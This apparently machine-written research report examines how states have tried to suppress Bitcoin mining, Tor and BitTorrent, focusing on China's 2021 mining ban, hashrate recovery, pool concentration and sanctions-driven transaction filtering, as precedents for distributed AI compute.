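# Can states suppress distributed networks? The record of Bitcoin mining, Tor and BitTorrent, and what it implies for distributed AI compute

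## What would it mean for a state to suppress a distributed network?

In a distributed network, many computers with different owners jointly provide a service that a single company or agency would otherwise run on its own machines. Bitcoin processes payments, Tor carries internet connections so that observers cannot easily tell who is talking to whom, and BitTorrent transfers large files. All three appeared in the 2000s and still run, although governments with police forces, courts and authority over internet providers have acted against each of them.

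This report examines the claim that AI computing power spread across many owners and countries could withstand a determined government and so act as a check on it. Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent are the obvious precedents, and whether they support the claim depends on what governments achieved against them.

People tend to confuse dispersal with decentralisation in this argument. A network is dispersed if its machines are in many places and have many owners. It is decentralised if no single party or small group can make decisions for it. A dispersed network can still be centralised, much like a supermarket chain with shops in a thousand towns and one head office. A chokepoint is a component or firm that the whole network depends on and that a state can reach. Even a very widely dispersed network may have several chokepoints.

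### Bitcoin mining

*Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) proposed electronic cash that people could send to each other without a financial institution. Nakamoto is a pseudonym, and the person or people behind it have not been identified. Digital money is easy to copy, so someone has to keep a record of who has paid whom to prevent double-spending, or using the same money twice. Banks usually keep that record. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers each hold a full copy of it, and a continual contest decides who may add the next batch of transactions, called a block.

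To enter the contest, a miner gathers pending transactions, usually those that offer the highest fees, and writes a short header containing a digest of them, a digest of the previous block, a time stamp and a number that the miner can choose freely. The miner then puts the header through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can predict without doing the computation. If the result, read as a number, falls below a target, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes the free number and tries again, because there is no faster way to find a valid result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) puts the hashrate, the number of guesses that all miners together make per second, at close to 800 exahashes (800 × 10^18), which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 guesses per block on average. Other computers can check the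 winning guess almost at once. The winner collects the fees plus newly created bitcoins, which have been set at 3.125 per block since April 2024.

Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, the software resets the target so that blocks keep arriving ten minutes apart on average. If half the mining hardware shut down, blocks would arrive every twenty minutes until the next reset. The old pace would then return, and the same reward would go to half as much hardware. So long as the price of bitcoin holds, a ban in one country therefore raises the income of every miner outside it.

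Bitcoin mining machines are widely dispersed (the 49 firms that answered the Cambridge survey ran theirs in 23 countries), but the choice of transactions is concentrated in a few mining pools. A small miner working alone could wait a very long time for a block, so most join a pool, which combines many miners' work and shares out the reward. The pool's operator normally decides which transactions go into the block, because the pool's server composes it. At the end of 2024, four pools (Foundry, Antpool, ViaBTC and F2Pool) accounted for more than 75% of the hashrate. Cambridge Judge Business School finds this less alarming than it looks, since miners can switch their machines to another pool almost instantly. It also reports signs that some nominally separate pools take their blocks from another provider. If so, control is more concentrated than the pools' individual shares suggest.

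### Tor

The Tor network runs on servers called relays, which volunteers operate. It had 32 of them, on two continents, when Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson presented its design in *Tor* (2004). In August 2026, 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, a third-party monitor, listed about 10,000.

A user's Tor software downloads a list of relays and builds a path, or circuit, through three of them (Syverson, *Practical Vulnerabilities of the Tor Anonymity Network*). It agrees on a secret key with the first relay, uses that connection to agree on a key with the second, and then adds the third in the same way. Each message leaves the user's computer in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. Only the first relay can see the user's address, and only the last can see the destination. The middle relay can see just the other two relays, so only the user's software has the full route.

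Tor's design does not hide the fact that somebody is using Tor, and Dingledine and colleagues said they were not trying to hide it. A government that cannot read the traffic can therefore still download the public list of relays, as any user can, and block the addresses on it. To address this weakness, Tor later added bridges, which are entry relays left off the public list, and pluggable transports, which change how the traffic looks to someone monitoring the network.

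Tor's relays are dispersed, but a small set of directory servers controls the list of relays that may join. The 1AEO dashboard counted ten of these servers, which are run by independent operators. Tor is therefore not decentralised by the definition above, though a state that wanted to take over the directory would have to win over several of those operators.

A distributed network's traffic can also become concentrated in a few internet carriers. Wang and Cho (2026), in *Who Carries Tor?*, estimated which carriers lay on the routes to Tor's relays between 2015 and 2025, giving more weight to relays with more bandwidth. In their 2024 snapshot, 59% of the weighted paths to exit relays, the last of the three relays in a Tor connection, crossed a single network, SURF. This happened because one Dutch non-profit, run by volunteers, expanded from fewer than 20 exit relays to more than 300, all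 of them behind SURF. The estimate comes from routing tables at four collection points, and real traffic may have taken other routes.

### BitTorrent

A popular file normally overloads the server that offers it. BitTorrent spreads the load by having downloaders upload to each other. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) has the publisher split the file into equal pieces, commonly of 256 kilobytes, and compute a hash of each one. The publisher puts the hashes in a small "torrent" file, along with the address of a tracker, a server that lists the computers currently sharing the file. When a user clicks on the torrent file on a web page, their software requests the list from the tracker and begins trading pieces with the computers on it, which together form a swarm.

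Participants download pieces in roughly random order, so most soon have something the others lack. The software checks each piece against its hash, which prevents a hostile participant from inserting a false one, and then offers the piece to everyone else. To encourage uploading, it sends pieces to the three participants that have recently supplied it fastest, and to a fourth that changes every thirty seconds to give newcomers a chance.

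In this first design the file is dispersed, but the tracker and the website with the torrent files are single servers that a court can order someone to switch off. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) removes the need for a tracker with a distributed hash table, in which "each peer becomes a tracker". Each participant picks a random 160-bit number, and each torrent has an identifier from the same range. The participants whose numbers are closest to a torrent's identifier store the addresses of its swarm. To find the swarm, software queries the closest participants it has on record. They return either the addresses or the contact details of participants that are closer still, and the search continues until it finds nobody closer.

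Two dependencies remain. A newly installed program has no contacts and must get its first few from somewhere, such as the torrent file. People also have to find the torrent file, which they mostly do through websites. With the hash table, BitTorrent is closer to being decentralised than either Bitcoin or Tor, and its weakest points lie outside the file-sharing protocol itself.

### Four things that "suppression" can mean

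Arguments about whether a ban "worked" often go wrong because the two sides have different results in mind. At least four are possible:

1. The state drives the network out of its territory. Machines inside the border shut down, or leave.
2. Use falls. The network still runs and people can still reach it, but fewer of them bother, or they use it less.
3. The state captures control. The network keeps running, and a government, or a firm under its orders, decides whom it serves.
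4. The network ends everywhere.

None of these implies another. Capture is the easiest to miss, because it can happen without any fall in the number of machines or users. A captured network loses its censorship resistance, the ability to keep serving users whom a powerful party wants to exclude. The brute-force way to capture Bitcoin is to own most of the hashrate. Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that this would take about 1.74 million modern machines at a price of $11 billion, plus $7.3 million a day in electricity, and that supply shortages would make the real cost "vastly higher". A government that could give orders to a few pool operators might gain some of the same control without buying anything, at least until the miners noticed and left.

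Shutting down a network everywhere is much harder. Bitcoin with a tenth of its miners would run slowly for some months, then return to its normal pace as the mining target reset, though it would be much cheaper to attack.

Whether China's June 2021 ban on mining succeeded depends on whether success is measured within China or worldwide. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the hashrate that pools reported from China dropped to practically zero in July and August, so the ban appeared to have worked there that summer. But in September more than a fifth of the world's reported hashrate was in China again. Nor did the ban lastingly reduce the worldwide total, which had fallen to 57 exahashes per second in late June but reached a record 248 by the following February.

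### Six levers

A government has six places at which to apply pressure, and the three networks differ in how exposed they are at each.

1. Hardware supply. Competitive mining requires ASICs, chips that do nothing except compute Bitcoin's hash function, so whoever controls the factories has a hold on the miners. Tor and BitTorrent run on any ordinary computer.
2. Electricity and premises. The firms in the Cambridge survey had 48% of the world's hashrate in mid-2024 and a power capacity of 7.3 gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of the Czech Republic. Loads like that need buildings and grid connections. A Tor relay is one more program on a server, and a BitTorrent user needs a laptop.
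3. Network traffic. Internet providers can block addresses or recognise a protocol by its form. The early protocols made this easy: a standard BitTorrent connection opens with the words "BitTorrent protocol" in plain text, and Stratum V1, the predominant protocol between miners and pools, has no encryption.
4. Intermediaries. These include mining pools, the exchanges where miners sell their coins, trackers, torrent websites, hosting companies and Tor's directory servers. One order to an intermediary can affect thousands of users.
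5. Identifiable people. Developers, site owners, relay operators and users can all face fines or prison if the state can find them. BitTorrent makes its users easy to find, because a tracker hands the addresses in a swarm to anyone who asks, an investigator included.
6. Legal substitutes. A convenient and lawful service, such as film streaming, may draw people away from file sharing without anybody touching the network. It has little to offer a dissident who uses Tor to read what the government forbids.

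A state's control over electricity, premises and local internet providers stops at its border. With only these powers, it can hope to remove a network's machines from its own territory and reduce use there. To capture or end the network, it also needs a power that works abroad, most likely control over a hardware maker or intermediary that the whole world relies on and that is within its jurisdiction or an ally's.

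### Why the evidence is hard to read

Tor exists to hide its users, so nobody can count them. Tor Metrics' *Reproducible Metrics*, the Tor Project's account of its own statistics, explains the workaround. Tor software regularly asks for a fresh list of relays, and the relays report how many such requests they answer from each country. The estimate is

users = requests ÷ share of activity covered by the reports ÷ 10,

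where the 10 is a guess at how many requests an average user's software makes in a day. A million requests, with half the activity covered, become 200,000 users. This is an average number of people connected at one time, and Tor Metrics is frank that it cannot tell how many distinct people lie behind it. For spotting changes that may be good enough. But if a crackdown leads people to connect for half an hour where they used to stay on all day, the estimate falls even though everyone is still there.

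For mining, the uncertain quantity is location. The figures for China come from a map by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), which used data from a few mining pools on the countries indicated by their miners' internet addresses. CCAF's *Methodology* puts the pools' combined share of world hashrate at 32% to 38% and notes that miners can disguise their addresses with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route connections through another location. The map gave Germany 3.06% and Ireland 1.97% of world hashrate in early 2022, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. They also doubted that a fifth of the world's hashrate could have reappeared in China within a month. It is more likely that many Chinese miners kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, which would make the zero recorded for China in July and August partly an artefact.

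The map ends in January 2022. The later Cambridge survey, which collected data directly from firms, found 75.4% of their activity in the United States, but American firms were more likely to respond than others, and firms that mine illegally have little reason to respond.

The effect of China's 2021 mining ban on hashrate is hard to measure, because nobody can observe that year without the ban, and hashrate also changes with the price of bitcoin and the arrival of better machines. The usual remedy is to compare China with places that had no ban over the same period. Tor Metrics does something similar to look for censorship. It takes the fifty countries with the most users, calculates how much their user numbers normally change from one week to the next, and flags any country outside that range. This is reasonable as long as a block in one country doesn't affect the others. Mining doesn't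 meet this condition, because a machine that leaves China may start up again in Texas and raise hashrate in a place used to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

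## What happened to Bitcoin mining after China banned it in 2021?

China was losing its lead in Bitcoin mining before the government banned it. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the country's share of world hashrate was 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, two months before the ban. These figures come from the Cambridge mining map. Part of the decline reflects growth elsewhere. Over the same period, the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%.

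Chinese miners were also used to moving. Each year they hauled their machines from Xinjiang, in the north-west, where they used coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season, and then back again. Over the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. So when the ban came, the industry could already move about half its capacity between distant provinces within a few months.

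The shutdown was abrupt. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reports that world hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly the share China had contributed just before.

The daily low of 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June probably exaggerates the collapse. Nobody can count the world's guesses directly, so analysts infer hashrate from how quickly blocks arrive and from the difficulty, a number that expresses how hard the current target is to hit:

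hashrate = difficulty × 2^32 × blocks found ÷ seconds elapsed.

The number of blocks found in a day depends partly on luck. With 144 expected, the count is often a dozen too high or too low, or 8%, and the percentage error is larger when blocks are scarce. The worst day of a bad month is therefore probably an unlucky day too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the United States had 26.18 EH/s in June, or 21.81% of the world total. That implies a monthly world average of about 120 EH/s, twice the lowest daily figure.

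By 21 December, hashrate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and it reached a record in February 2022. Between April and August, the United States and Kazakhstan each more than doubled their share, to 35.4% and 18.1% respectively. Kazakhstan's mining peaked in October, before power cuts, a week-long internet shutdown and a less welcoming government set it back.

### How much of China's mining really stopped?

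The map showed China at zero for two months, then at 30.47 EH/s in September. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, underground miners in China used small, scattered sites and often off-grid electricity. Some had probably mined all summer behind foreign IP addresses, while others may have only just restarted.

A comparison with the world total supports both explanations. The Cambridge country figures imply that world hashrate rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September. China's 30 EH/s could all have come from machines that had just restarted only if other countries lost more than 14 EH/s that month, and Kazakhstan, at least, was still growing. More likely, around half of it was already running in August but was attributed to other countries, while the other half may well be a real return.

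The drop in global hashrate in June allows another rough check. China had 46% of the world's hashrate in April, and the world total fell by 38%. If mining elsewhere had stayed constant, machines providing 8% of the old total would have kept running in China, about one in six of the Chinese fleet. If mining elsewhere grew, the share still running in China was smaller. So most Chinese miners did switch off at first, and the map's figure of zero was too low by a modest amount.

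Hidden miners had a reason to reappear under Chinese addresses, because using a distant proxy costs them money. The proxy delays their blocks, so a competitor's block may reach the rest of the network first, and the late one earns nothing. Miners therefore prefer a proxy near home if they think it is safe, and the Cambridge researchers believed that Chinese miners became more confident as the months passed. Ireland's reported share fell from 4.68% in August to 1.97% in January, which fits this account, since most of that share was probably proxy traffic.

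A good part of the recovery in Bitcoin mining after August 2021 seems to have taken place in China, despite the ban. World hashrate rose by about 67 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022. On the Cambridge figures, China supplied about 40 EH/s of that increase and the United States 28. Some of the Chinese increase was only a change in miners' reported location, but the familiar account that the miners went to the United States and Kazakhstan is still incomplete.

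### Why the hashrate came back

When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, each block earned its miner 6.25 new bitcoins. At one block every ten minutes, that came to 900 bitcoins a day. Suppose 100 equal miners share these, ignoring fees, so each earns 9 a day. Now suppose a government shuts down 50 of the miners.

At first the survivors gain nothing. Half as many guesses produce half as many blocks, so the network issues 450 bitcoins a day, and 50 miners still earn 9 each. This can last four weeks, since 2,016 blocks at twenty minutes apiece take 28 days. The software then compares the time taken with the intended 14 days and resets the difficulty:

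new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 ÷ 28.

Blocks arrive every ten minutes again, the network issues 900 bitcoins a day, and each survivor earns 18.

Miners who earn twice as much for the same electricity bill have good reason to buy more machines, and newcomers have good reason to start mining. Every machine that joins reduces the income of the others. If running one of these mining businesses costs the equivalent of 9 bitcoins a day, entry remains profitable until there are 100 of them again. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that, because the network pays out the same amount however many machines compete for it, hashrate should return to its old level after a ban unless the ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin.

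A shortage of new machines could delay this, because chip factories cannot double their output in a month. But in 2021 China had a large stock of idle machines that could earn more abroad than they ever had at home. Ibañez and colleagues point out that mining equipment is easy to move. Even the containers that house it are mobile, it takes few people to run, and some sites operate without a grid connection.

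*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that bitcoin's price fell by about $14,900 in mid-May 2021, from around $55,900. At the lower price, the surviving miners' 18 bitcoins would be worth what 13 had been worth before, still almost 50% more than they used to earn. The price then rose to a new record in November, which would have attracted machines whatever China had done. The hashrate record of the following February therefore doesn't show, by itself, how well the network absorbed the ban.

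### Did the ban leave mining in fewer hands?

Hashrate can recover fully even if fewer parties end up controlling it. Ju and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration by comparing Bitcoin with Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Both networks relied on mining in 2021, and the ban covered both. Bitcoin miners used single-purpose chips (ASICs), but Ethereum miners mostly used graphics processors (GPUs), which have many other uses and buyers.

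The authors call this difference resource flexibility, meaning how easily participants can acquire, deploy and redeploy what they need to take part. They expected a network with more flexible resources to stay decentralised after a shock, because small operators as well as large ones could afford to move.

For each day from July 2020 to March 2022, they counted the blocks credited to each recipient of mining rewards and calculated the Shannon entropy,

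H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is a recipient's share of that day's blocks. Entropy is high when many recipients have similar shares, and a value of H is equivalent to 2^H recipients of equal size. They then took the change in Bitcoin's entropy after the ban and subtracted the change in Ethereum's. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any influence that affected both networks equally.

After the ban, the entropy of Bitcoin's mining rewards, a measure of how evenly they are spread among recipients, fell by 0.209 bits relative to Ethereum, from 3.688 bits. That is like going from 13 equal recipients to 11. The number of recipients rose by about five, but the new ones were small.

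Ju and colleagues say that Bitcoin took more than six months to recover. Their estimates at sixty-day intervals stop at 180 days, when the loss was largest, so their figure is a lower bound and a weak guide to when Bitcoin recovered.

They compare this with two other events. In November 2022 Hetzner, a German hosting company, locked the servers of customers running Solana, another cryptocurrency network. Under Solana's proof-of-stake system, participants called validators deposit coins instead of running mining machines. Validators with about a fifth of the deposited coins dropped out, and entropy fell by 0.378 bits from 8.787. The authors calculate from the speed of the rebound that Solana needed about 49 days to recover.

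The other event was the Merge of September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake. The entropy of its block production rose from 3.87 bits to 5.14, equivalent to going from 15 equal participants to 35. Nearly 700 more participants were producing blocks each day, but most were small, and the largest participants still dominated, with about four producing a majority of the blocks, compared with three before.

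Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither event closely resembles the ban. A Solana validator whom Hetzner threw out could rent a server from another company, even in Germany, and move the coins within hours, whereas a Chinese miner had to leave the country or hide. That alone could explain a large difference in recovery time. The Merge was a planned redesign that lowered the barriers to entry, and nobody was attacking the network.

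The comparison between Bitcoin and Ethereum under the same ban is the stronger part of the study, but it also has problems, because block rewards often go to mining pools whose miners may be anywhere. Entropy would not change if every miner in a pool moved from Sichuan to Texas and stayed with the pool, but it might change a great deal if many miners switched pools without moving. When Ju and colleagues looked for individual addresses that stopped receiving rewards after the ban, they found about seven, which together had 0.0147% of the network's hashrate. The visible changes were in the pools. Those of Binance and Huobi shrank, while Antpool and ViaBTC grew.

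The timing is also hard to interpret. The authors split the period in two and found almost no effect up to the end of July, while miners were switching off, and a loss of 0.497 bits from August onwards, when hashrate was recovering. Large firms may have found it easier to restart elsewhere, as the hypothesis predicts, or miners may have changed pools for reasons unrelated to their hardware. Data on reward recipients cannot distinguish between these explanations.

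The study also cannot separate the effect of hardware type from the effect of how severely the ban hit each network. A larger share of Bitcoin's mining was in China, so the ban hit it harder. The authors measure this exposure by how far each network's hashrate fell after its May peak, which was 51.1% for Bitcoin and 25.8% for Ethereum. When they add exposure to the calculation, the estimate changes only from −0.209 to −0.201, and they interpret this as a sign that exposure does not explain the result.

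With only two networks, that check cannot fail. Exposure is zero for both before the ban. Afterwards it is always 0.258 for Ethereum and 0.511 for Bitcoin, so

exposure = 0.258 × after + 0.253 × treatment,

where "after" is 1 for both networks once the ban begins and "treatment" is 1 only for Bitcoin from then on. The calculation already contained both of those variables, so exposure adds no information. The published coefficients confirm this: −0.201 + 0.253 × (−0.032) = −0.209, which is the first estimate again. To separate the two explanations, the authors would need more mined networks, including some that used ASICs but had few miners in China.

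The entropy result is also fragile. The estimate shrinks to −0.152, −0.109 or −0.022 bits, depending on the adjustment for fees, hashrate and other differences between the networks, and only the −0.152 estimate differs significantly from zero. The paper calls the result robust, which seems too strong.

Some of their background figures also need correcting. They put China's share of Bitcoin mining before the ban at about 75%, but that is Cambridge's figure for September 2019, and the share had fallen to 46% by April 2021. They also say the map shows no Chinese mining in June and July, but in Cambridge's data those two months are July and August.

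Bitcoin mining became more dispersed by country after the ban, with the largest national share falling from China's 46% in April 2021 to America's 38% in January 2022. This did not make mining more decentralised, as there is a reasonable case that rewards became more concentrated among Bitcoin's pools. The explanation offered for that concentration is plausible but unproven.

### China's miners in 2025 and 2026

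For several years after the map ended, estimates of China's share were based on very little evidence. Ibañez and colleagues needed a figure for their carbon model, so they set the share at 15% from February 2022.

The best recent series comes from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in October 2025, third behind the United States and Russia. That was about 145 EH/s, nearly as much as the whole world had in January 2021. Mining machines have become far more efficient since then, so China's miners use much less electricity than this comparison suggests, but mining in China had still not ended more than four years after the ban.

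China's share of global hashrate had fallen to 12.2% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The table lists these estimates alongside the older ones from Cambridge.

| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | October 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
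| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 15.5% | 17.2% |

The first three columns use pool data and the last two use Hashrate Index's mix of private data and estimates, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

It is unclear whether the Chinese government contributed to the latest decline. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) described both a revival of mining in Xinjiang and rumours of police raids there. Reports of large shutdowns in the province followed in December 2025, but their scale is disputed. Country estimates show that between October 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, China lost about 30 EH/s, a fifth of its total, while the United States lost 44 EH/s, or 11%. China's proportionally larger loss is compatible with some enforcement, but the American loss shows that hashrate could fall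 substantially in that period without raids.

### A decline without a ban

World hashrate exceeded 1,000 EH/s in late 2025. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that it had fallen to about 868 EH/s by late July 2026. It then recovered somewhat, and *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (inbitcoinwetrust, 2026) cites a Hashrate Index estimate of 941 EH/s for the end of September.

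The difficulty followed the same path. It reached a record of almost 156 trillion on 29 October 2025, fell 19% to 126 trillion by July 2026, and recovered to 148 trillion by the autumn. According to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* (2026), the period since the October record is the longest Bitcoin has gone without a new one, longer than in 2011 and 2012, when the price fell by about 94%. The difficulty fell again in November 2026, by 9.13% to 134.82 trillion, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026). By the formula above, that corresponds to about 965 EH/s when blocks arrive every ten minutes.

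The main cause seems to be the fall in bitcoin's price. Hashrate Index's analysts, cited by ForkLog (2026) in April, noted that bitcoin had lost about half its value since its $124,000 peak. Daily income from a petahash per second of mining power (a thousandth of an exahash per second) had dropped to a record low of $27.89. The analysts estimated that 252 EH/s of old machines had gone offline as a result, and attributed the shifts between countries to profitability rather than geopolitical conflict. World hashrate fell by only about 60 EH/s that quarter, so if their estimate is right, newer machines must have replaced most of the lost capacity.

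Bitcoin's design adds to the pressure, because the number of new bitcoins per block halves roughly every four years. To keep a miner's income from new coins constant, the price has to double in that time, or rise about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). The economist Saifedean Ammous, quoted by CryptoPotato, argues that miners have also lost their privileged access to cheap power, since AI companies now want the same sites.

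These new customers have been lucrative for some miners. Hut 8 had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to ChinaTechNews. Core Scientific, which plans to stop mining by the end of 2026, took in $215.4 million in the third quarter from customers who keep their own computers in its data centres, up from $15 million a year earlier. It is unclear how much of the worldwide decline this shift explains. inbitcoinwetrust cautions that the American figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effects of thin margins, power cuts and changes in equipment.

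The worked example shows why this decline has lasted longer than the one in 2021. If the price of bitcoin halves and no government closes any of the businesses, each of the 100 miners still receives 9 bitcoins a day, but they are worth what 4.5 used to be worth, and costs have not changed. Miners drop out until 50 are left, each receiving 18 bitcoins a day. That only just covers their costs, so nobody has a reason to join. The difficulty adjustment merely keeps the remaining miners in business, whereas after a ban it makes mining more profitable for everyone outside the country and so attracts replacements.

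Real miners are less sensitive to price than the hypothetical ones. Bitcoin lost about half its value, yet hashrate at the end of September 2026 was only about 9% lower than a year earlier. A miner who has already paid for an ASIC will keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, because the machine can't do anything but mine. As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, inflexible equipment protects a network when rewards fall, although it is a disadvantage when miners have to move.

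China's ban cut hashrate by 38% in a month, and hashrate recovered almost all of the loss within six months. Market conditions have so far caused a much smaller drop, but it has lasted a year. In 2021, owners shipped their machines elsewhere because the machines still had value after the ban made the Chinese sites worthless. In 2026, a site with a large power connection may be worth more than the machines in it, and old ASICs would not be profitable anywhere. A government that wanted to reduce Bitcoin mining worldwide would have to make it less profitable everywhere.

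## Who decides which transactions go through when mining is dispersed?

A government can keep a payment out of Bitcoin without switching off any mining machines if it controls whoever chooses the transactions, usually the operator of a mining pool.

Miners accept this arrangement because solo income is irregular. In October 2026, when the network ran at about 960 EH/s, a machine making 200 trillion guesses per second would have found a block about once in 91 years. A firm with five thousand such machines would average one block a week, but it would have a 12% chance of finding none in a fortnight and would still owe for the electricity.

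A pool smooths this out by paying for near misses, called shares. A share is a guess that misses the real target but meets an easier one, which proves that the miner is working. Under the common pay-per-share system,

payment per share = block reward × share difficulty ÷ block difficulty.

If shares are a million times easier to find than blocks, each earns a millionth of the reward, whether or not the pool finds a block that day. This moves the risk from the miner to the operator, who needs large reserves to survive a run of bad luck (Doger and Ulukus 2026, *All-out Attack*). Small pools find it harder to offer the same terms.

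The operator also composes the block, and its members never receive the list of transactions. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), by b10c, a pseudonymous developer who monitors the pools, describes how members receive a short list of hashes instead. The pool's software hashes the transactions in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest remains for the block header. A member may change only the coinbase transaction, which pays out the reward. To recompute the digest after such a change, the member's machine needs just one hash from each level of the calculation. Twelve or thirteen hashes can stand for several thousand transactions, so the member can mine without knowing which payments the machine is helping to confirm.

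### How few pools make a majority?

The shares below come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, which counts the blocks that carry each pool's name over about a week.

| Pool | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |

A week's count depends partly on chance, with a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points for a pool of Foundry's size. A longer average gives similar results. *Five Pools Dominate Bitcoin Mining. Who Decides Whether Your Payment Gets Through?* from In Bitcoin We Trust cites 30-day shares of 63.6% for the three largest pools and 80.1% for the five largest.

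The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together have a majority. In October, Foundry and AntPool had 47.6% and F2Pool brought the total to 64.0%, so the coefficient was three, as it had been in May.

There is good evidence that some pools with their own names don't make their own decisions about which transactions to include. Between June and September 2024, b10c recorded 690,000 jobs that 24 pools and pool configurations sent to miners, and compared the hashes in them, giving more weight to hashes that cover more transactions. Two ordinary, independent pools scored about 1% for similarity, because small differences in the transactions each has received soon change the hashes. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com 98%. The smaller pools most likely relay AntPool's jobs under their own names.

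A shared mistake supports the same conclusion. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* reports that in March 2025, AntPool and four smaller pools all sent out jobs for invalid blocks that would have created more new bitcoins than the rules allow.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear. Sometimes two valid blocks appear at the same height, and every pool must choose which one to extend. *f2pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) records a case in July in which Poolin, Ultimus, Binance and CloverPool (the renamed BTC.com) switched from one block to the other after about seven seconds, while AntPool did not switch. AntPool and its assumed partners split again in August, and b10c suspects in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026) that they use separate but connected servers. If so, the smaller pools do more than copy AntPool's jobs, though they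 may still depend on the same company for their own.

mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists eleven pools in the assumed group. The members that appear in the October table had 31.75% of the blocks between them. Counted as one party, they and Foundry had 58.3%, which lowers the Nakamoto coefficient to two. But the case is stronger for some members than for others. In 2024, Luxor's jobs sometimes came from a different pool altogether, SBI Crypto, and b10c says that nobody has proved a single entity is behind the group.

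Pools used to be less concentrated. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) found that the two largest had less than 30% of the hashrate in May 2017 and more than 55% in December 2023. Most of that increase came after China's ban, when the mining machines had spread across more countries.

### Pools that have refused transactions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with, and the lists include cryptocurrency addresses for some of them. In March 2021 the American mining company Marathon announced a pool that would exclude payments involving those addresses. It mined what it called its first "clean" block on 6 May and dropped the policy on 31 May. That block shows little about filtering in practice. b10c's *miningpool-observer* reports that it lacked five transactions that b10c's server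 would have included, but that these had appeared only 12 seconds earlier and may not have reached the pool in time.

F2Pool's filtering is better documented. In November 2023, b10c reported four F2Pool blocks that had probably left out payments subject to US sanctions. The pool's co-founder, Wang Chun, then said he would disable the filter, according to TheEnergyMag's *F2Pool Co-Founder Says OFAC Transaction Filter Disabled* (2023). F2Pool is Chinese, and The Defiant's *Non-US Bitcoin Miner Gets Caught Censoring Transactions* described its filtering as apparently the first case of a non-American pool following US sanctions.

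A year later the filter seemed to be back. An exchange had moved customers' coins in more than a hundred transactions that involved sanctioned addresses. Thirteen of them missed the first block that could have included them, as did two tiny payments that other people had sent to sanctioned addresses. In *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks*, b10c (2025) checked each for an innocent explanation. Some had appeared too recently, and others had lost their place to transactions with higher fees, but no such explanation fitted nine F2Pool blocks. In one, F2Pool left out a sanctioned transaction and included another of almost the same size and form that paid a slightly lower fee per byte. A pool trying to maximise its fees would have chosen the sanctioned one. Other pools included the missing payments in the blocks that followed.

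### Ethereum and Tornado Cash

Sanctions had a much larger effect on Ethereum, where the choice of transactions is further removed from the people who nominally produce the blocks. Since the Merge of September 2022, the software has picked one validator every twelve seconds to propose a block. Most validators let specialists called block builders assemble it. Builders look for the most profitable combination of transactions and bid to have their block proposed. A relay receives their blocks and shows the validator only the headers and the bids. The relay releases the contents only after the validator signs the header with the best bid. Like a member of a Bitcoin pool, the validator commits to transactions it has not seen. A validator can also build a block itself, but it usually earns less.

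On 8 August 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes deposits from many people so that outsiders cannot easily match them to withdrawals. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder billions of dollars, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The largest relay, run by the research company Flashbots, screened out transactions involving Tornado Cash. On 21 November 2022, 79% of blocks came through relays that screened for sanctions, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. By the following February, the share had fallen below half because validators had moved to relays without filters.

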